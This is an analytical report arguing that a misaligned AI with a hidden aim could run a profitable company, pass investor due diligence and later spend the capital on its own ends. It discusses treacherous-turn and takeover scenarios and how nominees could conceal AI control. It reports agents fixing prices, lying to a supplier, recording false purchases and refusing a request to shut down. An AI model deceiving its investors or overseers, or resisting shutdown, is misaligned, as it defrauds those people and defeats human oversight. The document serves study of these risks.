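# Why a profitable AI-run business might pass investor scrutiny untouched

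## The argument and the ideas it relies on

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing about such systems deals with hacking, weapons or mass persuasion. A less dramatic possibility is that a misaligned AI runs a sound and profitable company, raises money from investors and later spends it on its own ends. The investors might notice nothing, because they check companies for fraud and poor prospects, and this company would show neither.

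An AI-run business is a company in which an AI system makes the main decisions, whether or not people own it or hold its formal offices. A hidden aim is a goal that the AI pursues through the company without investors' knowledge. The argument is that an AI-run business with a hidden aim could look exactly like a good investment to everyone who puts money into it.

### What an AI would want with money

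An AI system has an aim, as this report uses the word, if it keeps choosing actions that bring about a certain outcome even as its circumstances change. It doesn't need feelings to do this. Its aim can differ from the one its developers intended because they train modern systems rather than writing their goals line by line. A system's goals come from that training and from the instructions and memories it picks up afterwards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that no human fully controls or observes this mixture.

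Money would probably help an AI pursue whatever aim it turns out to have. Writers on AI risk call a goal that serves some further goal "instrumental", and they expect systems with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares this with driving, where motorists with different destinations nearly all stop for fuel. Arbel and colleagues give a more concrete version, the resource constraint thesis. An AI cannot act without compute, the processing power it runs on, and somebody has to pay for that compute. Capital also buys goods, services and the help of people in the physical world. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists all three among the attractions of digital money for an AI agent.

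This reasoning has a gap, because an AI may not pursue money even if money would be useful for its aim. An AI whose aim ends with its current task has little use for savings, so the argument about investors applies only to systems with longer-term aims.

A need for money also doesn't determine how a system would get it, since theft and fraud are often quicker than trade. The case for expecting honest business rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and follows its own values once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak AI does better by coordinating with others and trading to mutual benefit, which can make it seem to have their interests at heart. Once it can take what it wants and resist shutdown, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. A company that pays its staff and suppliers and delivers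 what it sells is a plain example of mutually beneficial trade. The theory therefore predicts that a patient misaligned system would trade honestly, just as anyone would expect an aligned one to.

### What investors do

Companies that need more money than they earn can raise it from equity investors or lenders. Equity investors buy shares, which make them part-owners, so they gain or lose with the value of the business. Lenders don't own part of the business and want their loan repaid with interest, so they care mainly about whether the borrower can pay. Both carry out due diligence, which means checking a company before putting money in. Equity investors often also negotiate governance rights, which give them powers over the company after they have invested, such as board seats, votes, vetoes and access to information.

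Economists treat all this as a response to one problem. The investor supplies the money, somebody else decides how to use it, and their interests may conflict. *Venture Capitalists As Principals* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2000) compares three remedies from theory with what venture capitalists, who buy equity in young companies, do in practice. The investor can write a contract that rewards good behaviour, collect information before investing to screen out "unprofitable projects and bad entrepreneurs", and monitor the company once it has the money. In the contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied, which covered 213 investments in 119 companies, venture capitalists bargained separately over shares of the profits, votes, board seats and claims on the proceeds if the company is wound up or sold.

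"Bad entrepreneurs" is the closest that scheme comes to mentioning hidden aims, and the connection is loose. The contracts address familiar human conflicts, such as an entrepreneur putting in too little effort or threatening to leave when the company cannot do without them.

A lender's checks have even less to do with a company's purpose. Arbel and colleagues explain that before a bank lends to a limited liability company, it checks the state registry to confirm that the company exists and is in good standing. It also identifies the managing members and contacts them to confirm that the person requesting the loan has the authority to do so. These steps establish who is speaking for the company, so a borrower with genuine papers and a strange purpose would pass them.

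### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before they put money in, investors check a company for false accounts and for a weak business.
2. This company keeps true accounts and has a strong business.
3. At no other point in the process do investors find out what the company's controller wants.
4. After investing, they use their powers mainly against companies that disappoint them, and this company does not disappoint them.

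Conclusion: a misaligned AI that runs such a company can obtain investors' money and go on running the company undisturbed.

The argument does not depend on careless investors or falsified figures, and it would also apply to a human founder with a secret cause. It does not establish how likely a hidden aim is in the first place. If aligned and misaligned systems both produce clean accounts and good profits, seeing those results should not change anyone's estimate much. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a test result occurs when a suspicion is true than when it is false. When the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way, and the argument is that the ratio is near 1 when ordinary due diligence is used to test for hidden aims.

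The assumption of a strong business carries more weight than it appears to. It demands an AI that is good at business, obviously, but it also rules out an AI that helps itself to the company's resources as it goes along. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models exactly that second kind of AI. Each firm in the model has a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. The AI puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task its owner did not authorise. It chooses b to maximise

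m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the AI's reward from the unauthorised task, which grows more slowly as the AI diverts more capacity. The term m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. That risk rises with X, the total diversion across all firms. The AI stops diverting capacity when one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would increase f.

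In this model, every unit of diversion lowers profit. A heavy diverter therefore runs a visibly worse company than it could, and an investor who screens for weak businesses has at least some chance of rejecting it. Market prices also discourage diversion. When AIs do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion.

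None of this covers an AI that waits, because in the benchmark version of the model the AI allocates its capacity only once and so cannot build up the company now and divert capacity later. An AI that regards profit as the means to its aim has good reason to keep b at zero for years. Pinter also assumes that the owner knows what the AI values but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. If the AI's aim is hidden, the owner lacks that knowledge too.

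The claim that investors never learn what the controller wants is the easiest of the four to refute, because it allows no exceptions. A single routine question that a misaligned AI could not answer convincingly would refute it. So would an alignment audit, which examines an AI system for aims it does not reveal, if such audits worked and investors asked for them. The premise about what happens after the investment is weak because it describes a habit, which an investor with a seat on the board can break at any meeting.

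### Hidden aims and hidden controllers

Investors may not know what a company's controller wants, who the controller is, or both. A hidden controller is a person or AI that directs a company while others appear to direct it. In law, a company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of who is listed on paper. A nominee holds shares or office for another party and follows that party's instructions.

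(a) People own the company and openly let an AI run it.

(b) An AI directs the company from behind human nominees.

(c) The company is AI-run and has no effective human owner.

Case (a) already exists in a small way. Skyfall AI announced in November 2026 that its system was running three businesses the firm had bought, with a human owner still setting the direction. Arbel and colleagues want the law to adopt the same arrangement, in the form of an "A-corp" that AIs would manage and identifiable humans would have to own. Only the aim is hidden here, and the owners may know no more about it than the investors do. This makes due diligence difficult, because a founder who assures investors that the company has no undisclosed purpose can be sincere, and an interviewer looking for signs of a lie would find none.

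In case (b), somebody is lying or at least keeping quiet. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a scenario of this type, in which a user tells an AI agent to make "lots of money" and people working under the agent's direction establish a company, arrange its governance and financing, and hold meetings in person. That business is an illegal pyramid scheme, so ordinary fraud checks could uncover it. If the business were sound, the use of nominees would be the only thing left for those checks to find.

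In *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a group called the Omegas that uses a powerful AI to build exceptionally profitable firms all over the world. The group controls these firms through a chain of intermediaries. The hidden controllers are human and keep the AI locked up, but the corporate structure would work equally well for an AI. The story weakens the argument in one respect, because the new firms mostly stay off the stock market, on the pretext that profit-seeking shareholders would block their spending on community projects. The Omegas therefore avoid investors' scrutiny rather than pass it, which they can do because the firms earn so much.

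In case (c), unlike (b), no human is behind the company, and an investor might or might not know this. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that American law already permits such a company. A rule that makes companies name their beneficial owners is relevant to (b) and (c), where the true answer would be startling. In (a), the company can name its owners correctly without revealing the hidden aim.

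### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts come from writings that had other purposes, and the fit is imperfect.

The nearest thing to a source for this argument is a 2021 story by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In the story, automated systems design and run factories, and other automated systems invest in them using complicated forecasts and machine-made audits. People gradually lose the ability to follow the decisions, so they judge the companies "by results": shareholders receive their money and customers like the products. Early on there are frauds. One investor's AI adviser puts the investor's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People fix these problems by penalising any fraud that later comes to light and by auditing the auditors. The checks on fraud keep improving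 but do not prevent the catastrophe at the end of the story. For the argument about investors, this improvement in the checks matters more than the catastrophe itself.

The argument about investors relies on a variant of Christiano's story, not the main version. In the main version, the machines aim only to make things look good by the measures people use, and for a long time they do this by doing good work. The disaster comes when they seize the sensors and records that people rely on and fill them with good news forever. In the variant, an AI has some unrelated goal and performs well to gain power it can use later. It would not need to corrupt any sensor, only to make sure that people could not take back the resources it held. Christiano did not present the story as his forecast, since it assumed that alignment was harder, and society more competent, than he expected.

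Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, returned to a similar world, where AI systems "run most investment firms" and other AI systems catch most of their bad behaviour. He argued that penalties for misconduct might not be enough, because a system that people punish for misbehaving may learn either to behave or to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people detect. He thought it unclear which outcome training would produce. He also thought that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence of it would probably come first.

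The other main piece of the argument concerns growth. In 2021, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, Mark Xu considered an AI called Alice that escapes from Alpha, the firm that spent a trillion dollars to build it. Alpha still has between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so it is hard to see how Alice could catch up. Xu compared Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's fortune doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years, and that growth rate is unrealistically high. If the employee earned 10% a year and the fund 5%, it would take about 198 years.

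Xu responded by denying that money is the right measure. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and Alice is itself the product that Alpha sells. By Xu's figures, a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy of Alice, although his assumptions seem to give a maximum of only about $750 billion. Xu's answer doesn't involve investors, but an AI might want them because a company that relies on its own profits can grow only as fast as it earns, while one that attracts outside capital can multiply what it controls within a few years on ordinary returns. Investors would also become owners, with whatever rights they had negotiated, so an AI whose company earned enough might refuse their money, as the Omegas did.

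## How well AI systems run businesses and raise money today

The argument applies only if an AI can run a strong business, and at the end of 2026 the record is mixed. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on their own, seem able to run office vending machines at a profit, but the shop and the café they manage lose money. One firm reports fast-growing revenue at an online business that its AI manages, but revenue isn't profit. None of the reports on these ventures gives an audited profit figure.

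### Vending machines

The best-documented attempt to have an AI run a business is Project Vend, which the AI developer Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. In the first phase, in early 2025, the shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

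Claudius lost money. It sold tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, for less than it paid for them. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

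Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to missing tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), partly supports that diagnosis. Newer models took over, with tools to see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspected that the business made money despite this agent.

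Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of haggling by then, which probably helped. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were less friendly customers. When Anthropic handed the system over to them, they found several ways to get goods for free. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

By the middle of 2026, Andon's agents seemed harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 of Fortune's editors and reporters ordered supplies through a newer agent and tried to break it. The agent turned down a request that came with a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But it lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once, and it recorded purchases it had not made. An agent can make false entries like these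 without intending to deceive, but enough of them make a company's accounts inaccurate.

Andon Labs' vending business was making a profit by late 2025, the Korean journalist 유 (2026) reports in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?"*, and co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better at vending. The sums are small, however. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at a little over $14,000 across seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where curiosity about the AI shopkeeper presumably accounts for some of the sales. Anthropic shows the profits of its own machines in a chart but doesn't explain whether they allow for the cost of running the models or of the people who stocked the shelves. If they don't, the profits show only that the agent can sell goods for more than it paid for them,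 and an investor would want to know more than that.

### Simulated businesses

Andon also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, without the free labour and friendly customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, handling stock, prices and daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon estimates that a person with a good strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

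In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported a version of the test in which three models ran competing machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182. That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because the estimate comes from the version without rival agents. Developers have since released stronger models.

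The agents' methods matter more here than their earnings. They could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar conduct by another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations. It falsely told one supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on buying stock from it, so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

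The agents were pursuing the profits that the test rewards, so none of this is evidence of a hidden aim. But it does count against the assumption that an AI-run business would look clean. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and an investor's usual checks might turn up the legal risk to a real company that did it. The patient AI in the argument would have to be more law-abiding than Fable 5 was in these simulations, or much better at hiding what it did.

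### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon moved on to businesses with rent and wages. Its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna a credit card and $100,000. Thirteen days after the opening, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. It also included an admission that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease.

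That concession looks right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who visited about five months after the shop opened. Screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, the units of text AI developers charge for when people use their models. If Luna kept losing $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last less than eight months, although some of the early spending was presumably a one-time cost of fitting out the shop.

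Andon's café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and began in mid-April with $21,000. About four weeks later, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona handled much of the setup well, arranging the electricity and internet, advertising for staff and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff suspected a memory problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and Mona cannot take account of old orders that have dropped out of that text.

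Andon hoped in May that the losses reflected the cost of starting up, but by November this was harder to believe. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

Luna and Mona don't earn enough to pay for the compute they already use. A misaligned AI in their position would depend on its investors' money and have no surplus to spend on an aim of its own.

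### Online companies

Shops and cafés are a hard test because rent and wages are high and an AI agent can't do physical work. 유 reports that Andon expects software businesses to suit AI managers better. Skyfall AI's three acquisitions are the most direct test of that expectation so far. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes the firm's plan, as of July 2026, to buy one small online business for up to $1 million. Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and the firm wanted revenue to double within six months.

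By November Skyfall AI owned three businesses and had results from two. It says monthly revenue at the first grew by 2.3 times over the last quarter, which would already beat the July target. Revenue at the second had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. The AI had managed the third for only a week.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures, which would be impressive if they held up. Skyfall had been running the first business for "over two months", so part of the quarter may have come before the AI took over. Skyfall's announcement also contains no profit figures, and a company can raise its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Outsiders cannot check the claims because Skyfall has not named the businesses. It promised a public dashboard for each one, but these would show Skyfall's own numbers.

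Other firms sell tools that let anyone try the same thing. Andon has opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its own shops, which gives agents email, a telephone, banking and a web browser. Naïve, a Californian start-up, offers a similar package that also provides payment cards and forms a limited liability company, "so agents can operate as distinct legal and economic entities." The package covers the identity checks that banks and payment firms require, but Naïve does not explain in its announcement whose identity is checked, or report any profits from businesses that use the product.

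### Who owns these businesses and who decides

People still own or are responsible for all of the businesses described here. Andon's founders hold the lease on Andon Market, and Andon legally employs the two full-time workers Luna chose. Skyfall owns the three businesses it acquired. Naïve's customers are developers, who set their agents' budgets and approve sensitive actions.

How much these people decide is less clear, and the firms' own descriptions vary. Petersson told Lichtenberg that Andon's businesses have no human decision-makers. The SFGate reporter thought that people still had to approve everything Luna decided, and a clerk at the shop said it was almost as if he ran the place while an AI kept a checklist. In Project Vend, Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. In July, Skyfall planned to leave people only legal chores such as banking and taxes. By November it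 was also leaving "business-critical decisions" to the human owner, who writes rules for what the AI may do alone. For example, a rule might let the AI issue refunds of up to $30 but require it to ask about larger ones.

Some of the good performance may be due to the people who stepped in, so the figures may overstate how well the AI manages. These people are also well placed to notice if an agent starts to use the business for something else. It is uncertain how long they will be able to, because Skyfall's system rewrites parts of its own software as it learns, including its instructions and the tests it uses to judge results. An owner who examined the system in July might have had a rather different one by November, although Skyfall says every change must stay within the owner's rules.

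During the Fortune test, one of the staff, who was a customer of the shop, asked Andon's agent to shut itself down and hand the work back to a human, and it refused. A shop that any customer could close would be a poor investment. Refusing to obey the owner would be more worrying, but nobody reported that.

### Raising money

An AI that ran a good business would still have to persuade investors to back it. The nearest case is Lyzr, a New York start-up that builds AI agents and used one of them, SivaClaw, to help raise $100 million in 2026. *AI Is No Longer Just Building Companies* (Fry, 2026) reports that the agent drafted investment memos, communicated with more than 130 prospective investors and answered many of their first questions. It also tracked which pitch slides they spent longest on. When investors offered about $400 million, it helped the founders choose among them.

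The agent probably did little to create that demand. Fry points out that investors were eager to fund AI companies anyway, and Lyzr's co-founder said only that the agent made the process faster. The founders still told the company's story and negotiated the terms.

Better evidence that AI can persuade people to give money comes from charity fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, donors expect no return and seldom ask to see the accounts. The finding suggests that an AI could make a very good pitch, but it doesn't show how the AI would fare with an investor who checks the pitch against the accounts.

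Investors have been willing to back the idea of AI-run companies. Nexus Venture Partners led a $28.5 million round for Naïve in August 2026, and its partner Abhishek Sharma predicted that the next decade would be about "autonomous companies". Skyfall's backers include the asset manager Fidelity. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Air Street Capital was backing Fern Labs, which wanted to see how much of running a company agents could take over. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Andon among its companies, and its page *Andon Labs* advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

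All these firms told investors that AI would be in charge, and most were selling AI management as their product. Their success in raising money is therefore evidence about case (a), the openly AI-run company, but little evidence about whether an AI could raise money from behind human nominees. Even for case (a) the evidence is indirect, because the investors bought into start-ups whose human founders build or test the technology, rather than into a vending business or an online shop because its accounts looked good.

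The safeguards are also narrow. Naïve and Skyfall both advertise spending limits, human approval for larger decisions and records of what the agents do. Neither firm's announcement mentions testing what the agents are trying to achieve, and spending limits would do little to stop an AI that waits to act on its own goals.

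## What investors check before they invest

Investors have their best chance to learn about a company before they invest, because until then it has a reason to answer their questions. The argument's third premise is that investors never find out what the controller wants, so even one routine check that revealed a hidden aim would refute that premise. Most of the research on these checks covers venture capitalists. Private equity firms, which mostly buy into mature companies, have more financial data but ask for many of the same things.

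### The checks in order

Investors begin by screening companies quickly. At this stage they may have little more than a pitch deck, the slides in which a company describes itself, and they drop companies whose market looks too small or that fall outside the fund's field. A hidden aim will appear in the deck only if its author includes it. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For every investment it makes, the average firm considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among its partners, starts formal due diligence on about 5 and offers terms to 1.7. An AI might have trouble reaching even the first screening, though, because only about 10% of deals come from managers who approach the investor, while nearly 60% come through the investor's professional contacts, other investors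 or companies it already backs.

In meetings with management, investors ask why the founders chose this business and how they would spend the money. A founder who can't explain the plan may get no further. Investors are also most likely to ask what the founder ultimately wants in these meetings. If the business is openly AI-run, its human owner can give an honest but unhelpful answer, and the AI can answer fluently whatever its aim is. If the AI is hidden behind human nominees, they have a harder time because they must explain decisions they didn't make. Unless the AI is prompting them through an earpiece or on a second screen, an investor may notice that they can't answer a follow-up question without consulting someone. A meeting is therefore more likely to reveal that someone else controls the business than to reveal what that controller wants.

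In formal due diligence, investors ask for financial statements, forecasts and tax returns and compare them with bank records. Unpaid taxes, or sales that were never paid for, can stop a deal. The company then confirms in the contract that its figures are accurate. Under the US National Venture Capital Association's model stock purchase agreement (NVCA, 2024), the company promises that its statements fairly present its finances, that it has paid its taxes and that it has disclosed important changes since the last balance sheet.

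An AI's aim would affect these records only if the AI were already spending money on it, rather than waiting to pursue it later. That spending would most likely show up in the compute bill, since the AI could use compute for work unrelated to the business. But investors would struggle to tell whether the bill was excessive, because nobody has established what is normal for an AI-run business, and Andon's shop and café have large compute bills from ordinary trading.

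Investors also read the larger contracts and call some customers. They worry about companies that depend on one buyer, or whose customers can cancel if the ownership changes. They look for deals between a company and its insiders. The NVCA agreement requires the company to disclose its dealings with officers and directors, any debts to them or their families, and their interests in suppliers and competitors. The company also promises that no employee has an obligation to someone else that would interfere with promoting the company's interests.

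These promises are the closest the ordinary checks come to a search for divided loyalties. But they cover directors, officers, employees and sometimes consultants, and an AI manager is none of these. If the AI steered contracts to a particular cloud provider for reasons of its own, the company could probably still truthfully declare that no insider had an interest in the deal.

The technology review may not reveal that an AI runs the company, because it examines what the company sells and the AI may be only the manager. Investors ask whether the product works, who wrote the code and whether the company owns it, and they may withdraw if the core software turns out to belong to a founder's former employer. The NVCA agreement also exempts commercial software and cloud services on standard terms from one of its main disclosures about technology licences. A company that rents its AI manager from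 a developer on such terms might not have to mention it there, although it would have to list the contract elsewhere if the payments were large enough.

Lawyers check that the company exists, that its shares belong to the people it names and that nobody is suing it over anything important. A serious dispute about a founder's shares can stop a deal. The company also hands over its minute books and promises that they accurately record what the directors and shareholders decided. If the directors are nominees who vote as an AI instructs, the minutes can record their votes accurately without showing that the AI made the decisions. Official ownership registers may or may not reveal more.

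Investors run background and sanctions checks on a company's directors, officers and large shareholders. They search for convictions, bankruptcies, business bans and entries on sanctions lists, any of which may end the talks. Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents* describes a further barrier in British model contracts: a company may not issue shares to people under sanctions, and a director who comes under sanctions has to leave the board. All of these measures require an identifiable person with a history. An AI has no criminal record to find, so investors check the people around it, who may be respectable.

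Investors also call references, usually people who have worked with the founders. If a reference says a founder was dishonest, investors may reject a company that otherwise looks good. According to Gompers and colleagues, the average firm takes 83 days to close a deal, during which it calls ten references and spends 118 hours on due diligence, about three working weeks for one person. Late-stage investors, who back companies with longer records, call 13 references and spend 184 hours over 106 days.

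Investors don't routinely ask for evidence of what the controller wants at any point in this sequence, though the contracts do contain a few promises about intentions. In the NVCA agreement, the company says that, as far as it knows, no officer intends to leave. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes another, in which the company says it has no intention of becoming a "person of a country of concern", a category from American rules on investment in sensitive technology in China. A promise that the company has no undisclosed purpose would therefore fit naturally into such a contract, but it would be only as reliable as the signatories' knowledge.

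### What investors write down

Before the final decision, the partner in charge usually writes a memorandum on the reasons to invest and the risks. Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, read these memoranda for 67 investments that 11 firms made between 1987 and 1999. The two economists had already studied the contracts of all 67 companies.

They sorted the risks into three classes. Internal risks are those the entrepreneur knows more about than the investor, such as how capable the managers are or what they will do with the money. External risks, such as future demand and how competitors will react, are about equally uncertain for both. The third class, difficulty of execution, covers whether the company can make its product or strategy work. Neither side knows this in advance, but it depends partly on the entrepreneur.

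A hidden aim is an internal risk by this definition, because the controller knows about it and the investor does not. But the internal risks Kaplan and Strömberg counted were the quality of management, performance to date, the money at stake, the influence of other investors, the effort of monitoring and the price. None of their printed examples involves a founder's secret purpose. The closest is a chief executive with "a strong desire for acquisitions", which might well have cost the investors money, but they knew about it and planned to spend time evaluating each purchase.

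Management quality was a reason to invest in almost 60% of the memoranda and a risk in just over 61%. These figures are compatible because an investor may think highly of a founder but doubt their ability to build a team. Gaps in the team are the most common management risk the paper quotes. One company needed a chief executive, a finance chief and an operations chief, and another relied too heavily on one person.

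Many of the remaining comments are about competence and habits, and a capable AI might do well on some of them. In one memorandum, the investors praise a chief executive for being frugal, and an AI that needs no salary could easily match that. In about 15% of cases, the investors also worried about monitoring, including the possibility that a company would take up too much of their time. A company that ran smoothly without their help would look attractive in that respect.

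### Investors' interest in who runs the company

There is good evidence that investors care more about who is in charge than about anything else. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, 95% of firms called the management team an important factor in choosing investments and 47% called it the most important, compared with 37% that put something about the business first. Asked to explain past results, 96% of respondents mentioned the team for their successes and 92% for their failures. The paper also cites an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which the average angel investor, an individual who puts personal money into young companies, responded more strongly to information about the founders than to signs that the business was growing. A sceptic could therefore argue that an AI with strange aims would face its hardest test when investors assess who is in charge.

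Ability is the quality investors most often look for in a team, and more than two thirds of them mentioned it. Industry experience came next, followed by passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. Honesty is not in the ranking, perhaps because investors took it for granted or because the survey did not offer it as an answer. The omission therefore does not show that they ignore honesty, but the ranking offers little evidence that they spend their 118 hours studying motives.

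Investors also care less about the team as a company matures. Among early-stage investors, 53% ranked the team first, compared with 39% of late-stage investors. Slightly more late-stage investors, 42%, chose the business model, product, market or industry. An AI that had earned real profits for several years would deal mainly with late-stage investors, who give the most weight to its strongest evidence, the business itself.

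The second half of the sceptic's reply depends on whether the methods investors use to judge people would work on an AI. One method is to look at a track record, and an AI could have a longer one than any human founder if the same model had run other companies. That record would be good evidence of the AI's ability but much weaker evidence of its aims, because the AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to act on different ones (a "treacherous turn"). The record may also belong to a different system, since developers replace their models and some systems, such as Skyfall's, rewrite their own instructions.

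As a partial substitute for a founder's references, an investor could call other companies that use the same model and might well hear about real faults. Anyone who had bought from Claudius, for example, could have mentioned the discounts. But these companies would have dealt with a copy of the model that had different instructions and memories, whereas a good human referee may have known the founder for twenty years. The model's developer is probably a better referee if it has carried out alignment audits and will discuss the results, though it also has a financial interest in the model.

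Interviews are harder to apply to an AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) describes how investors judge founders partly by gut feeling, which combines an analysis of the facts with an emotional response to meeting the person. Gut feeling is fallible even with people, and the paper mentions extensive evidence of bias by gender and ethnicity. It is less informative with an AI, because a hesitation or a change of tone may not mean what it would in a human. However, an investor with access to a copy of the AI could interview it many times and change the circumstances each time. This would be closer to an alignment audit than to anything investors normally do.

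The incentives that reassure investors about human founders also work poorly on an AI. One founder in the memoranda won credit for having left a job at a competitor and mortgaged his house, because investors could see that he would suffer if the company failed. Most founders also have reputations to protect and fear prison. An AI has no house to lose and can't be imprisoned. The threat of shutdown works only while its owners can still carry it out. A share of the profits might seem to work perfectly even if it had no effect, because an AI that wanted money for later use would pursue profit anyway.

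The sceptic has a stronger case against nominees. An investor who calls ten people about a nominee may find that none of them remembers the nominee making a difficult decision. Investors could also reject an openly AI-run business because it has no team to back. In that case, hiring an experienced human chair might reassure them without changing the AI's aim.

### New questions about AI

Investors now ask companies some questions about AI, but they introduced most of them to deal with other problems. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) describes a clause that the NVCA had recently added to its model agreement. The company promises that it uses generative AI tools lawfully and within their licence terms, that it does not enter confidential information into tools that train on user input, and that it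 has not used the tools in ways that it believes would materially weaken its ownership of its intellectual property. The clause is optional, and a company run by an AI with a hidden aim could keep all three promises.

Britain followed in February 2025, when the BVCA, a trade body since renamed UK Private Capital, added AI warranties to its standard investment contracts (*Model Documents for Early Stage Investments*, 2025). A warranty is a promise that entitles the investor to claim compensation if it turns out to be false. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* (2025) notes that only the company gives the warranties in these documents, although many investors still ask founders to accept liability for them too. If the founders don't, an investor with a claim has to pursue a company that it partly owns.

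The British revision also changed the definition of awareness, which matters for promises a company makes only to the best of its knowledge. The old definition included facts that certain named people ought to have known. The new one instead requires those people to make reasonable enquiries. An owner who asked a few sensible questions and never suspected the AI probably wouldn't have broken a promise of this kind.

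LexisNexis' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations in Acquisition Agreements* reports a survey of more than 400 public purchase agreements for software businesses, only 10 of which contained AI-specific definitions or promises. Older intellectual property clauses already covered some of the same issues, which may partly explain the low number, and it has probably grown since.

One existing clause would be more useful than the standard ones. Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* reproduces an agreement in which the company lists all the material third-party AI technologies it uses. If the company were openly AI-run, the investor would learn from this list which model to investigate. If an outside AI were directing the company through nominees, leaving that AI off the list would be a false statement, and the investor could take legal action as with any other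 false statement. The agreement also mentions regular testing of the company's own AI for accuracy and reliability, but a capable misaligned AI could score highly on both.

The contract changes of October 2025 might incidentally help. Because of national security concerns, Foley & Lardner advise investors to add questions about compute locations to their checklists and to request supplier lists from companies that handle sensitive data. An investor who knew where all of a company's AI systems ran and who was paying for them would be more likely to notice a copy that had no business purpose.

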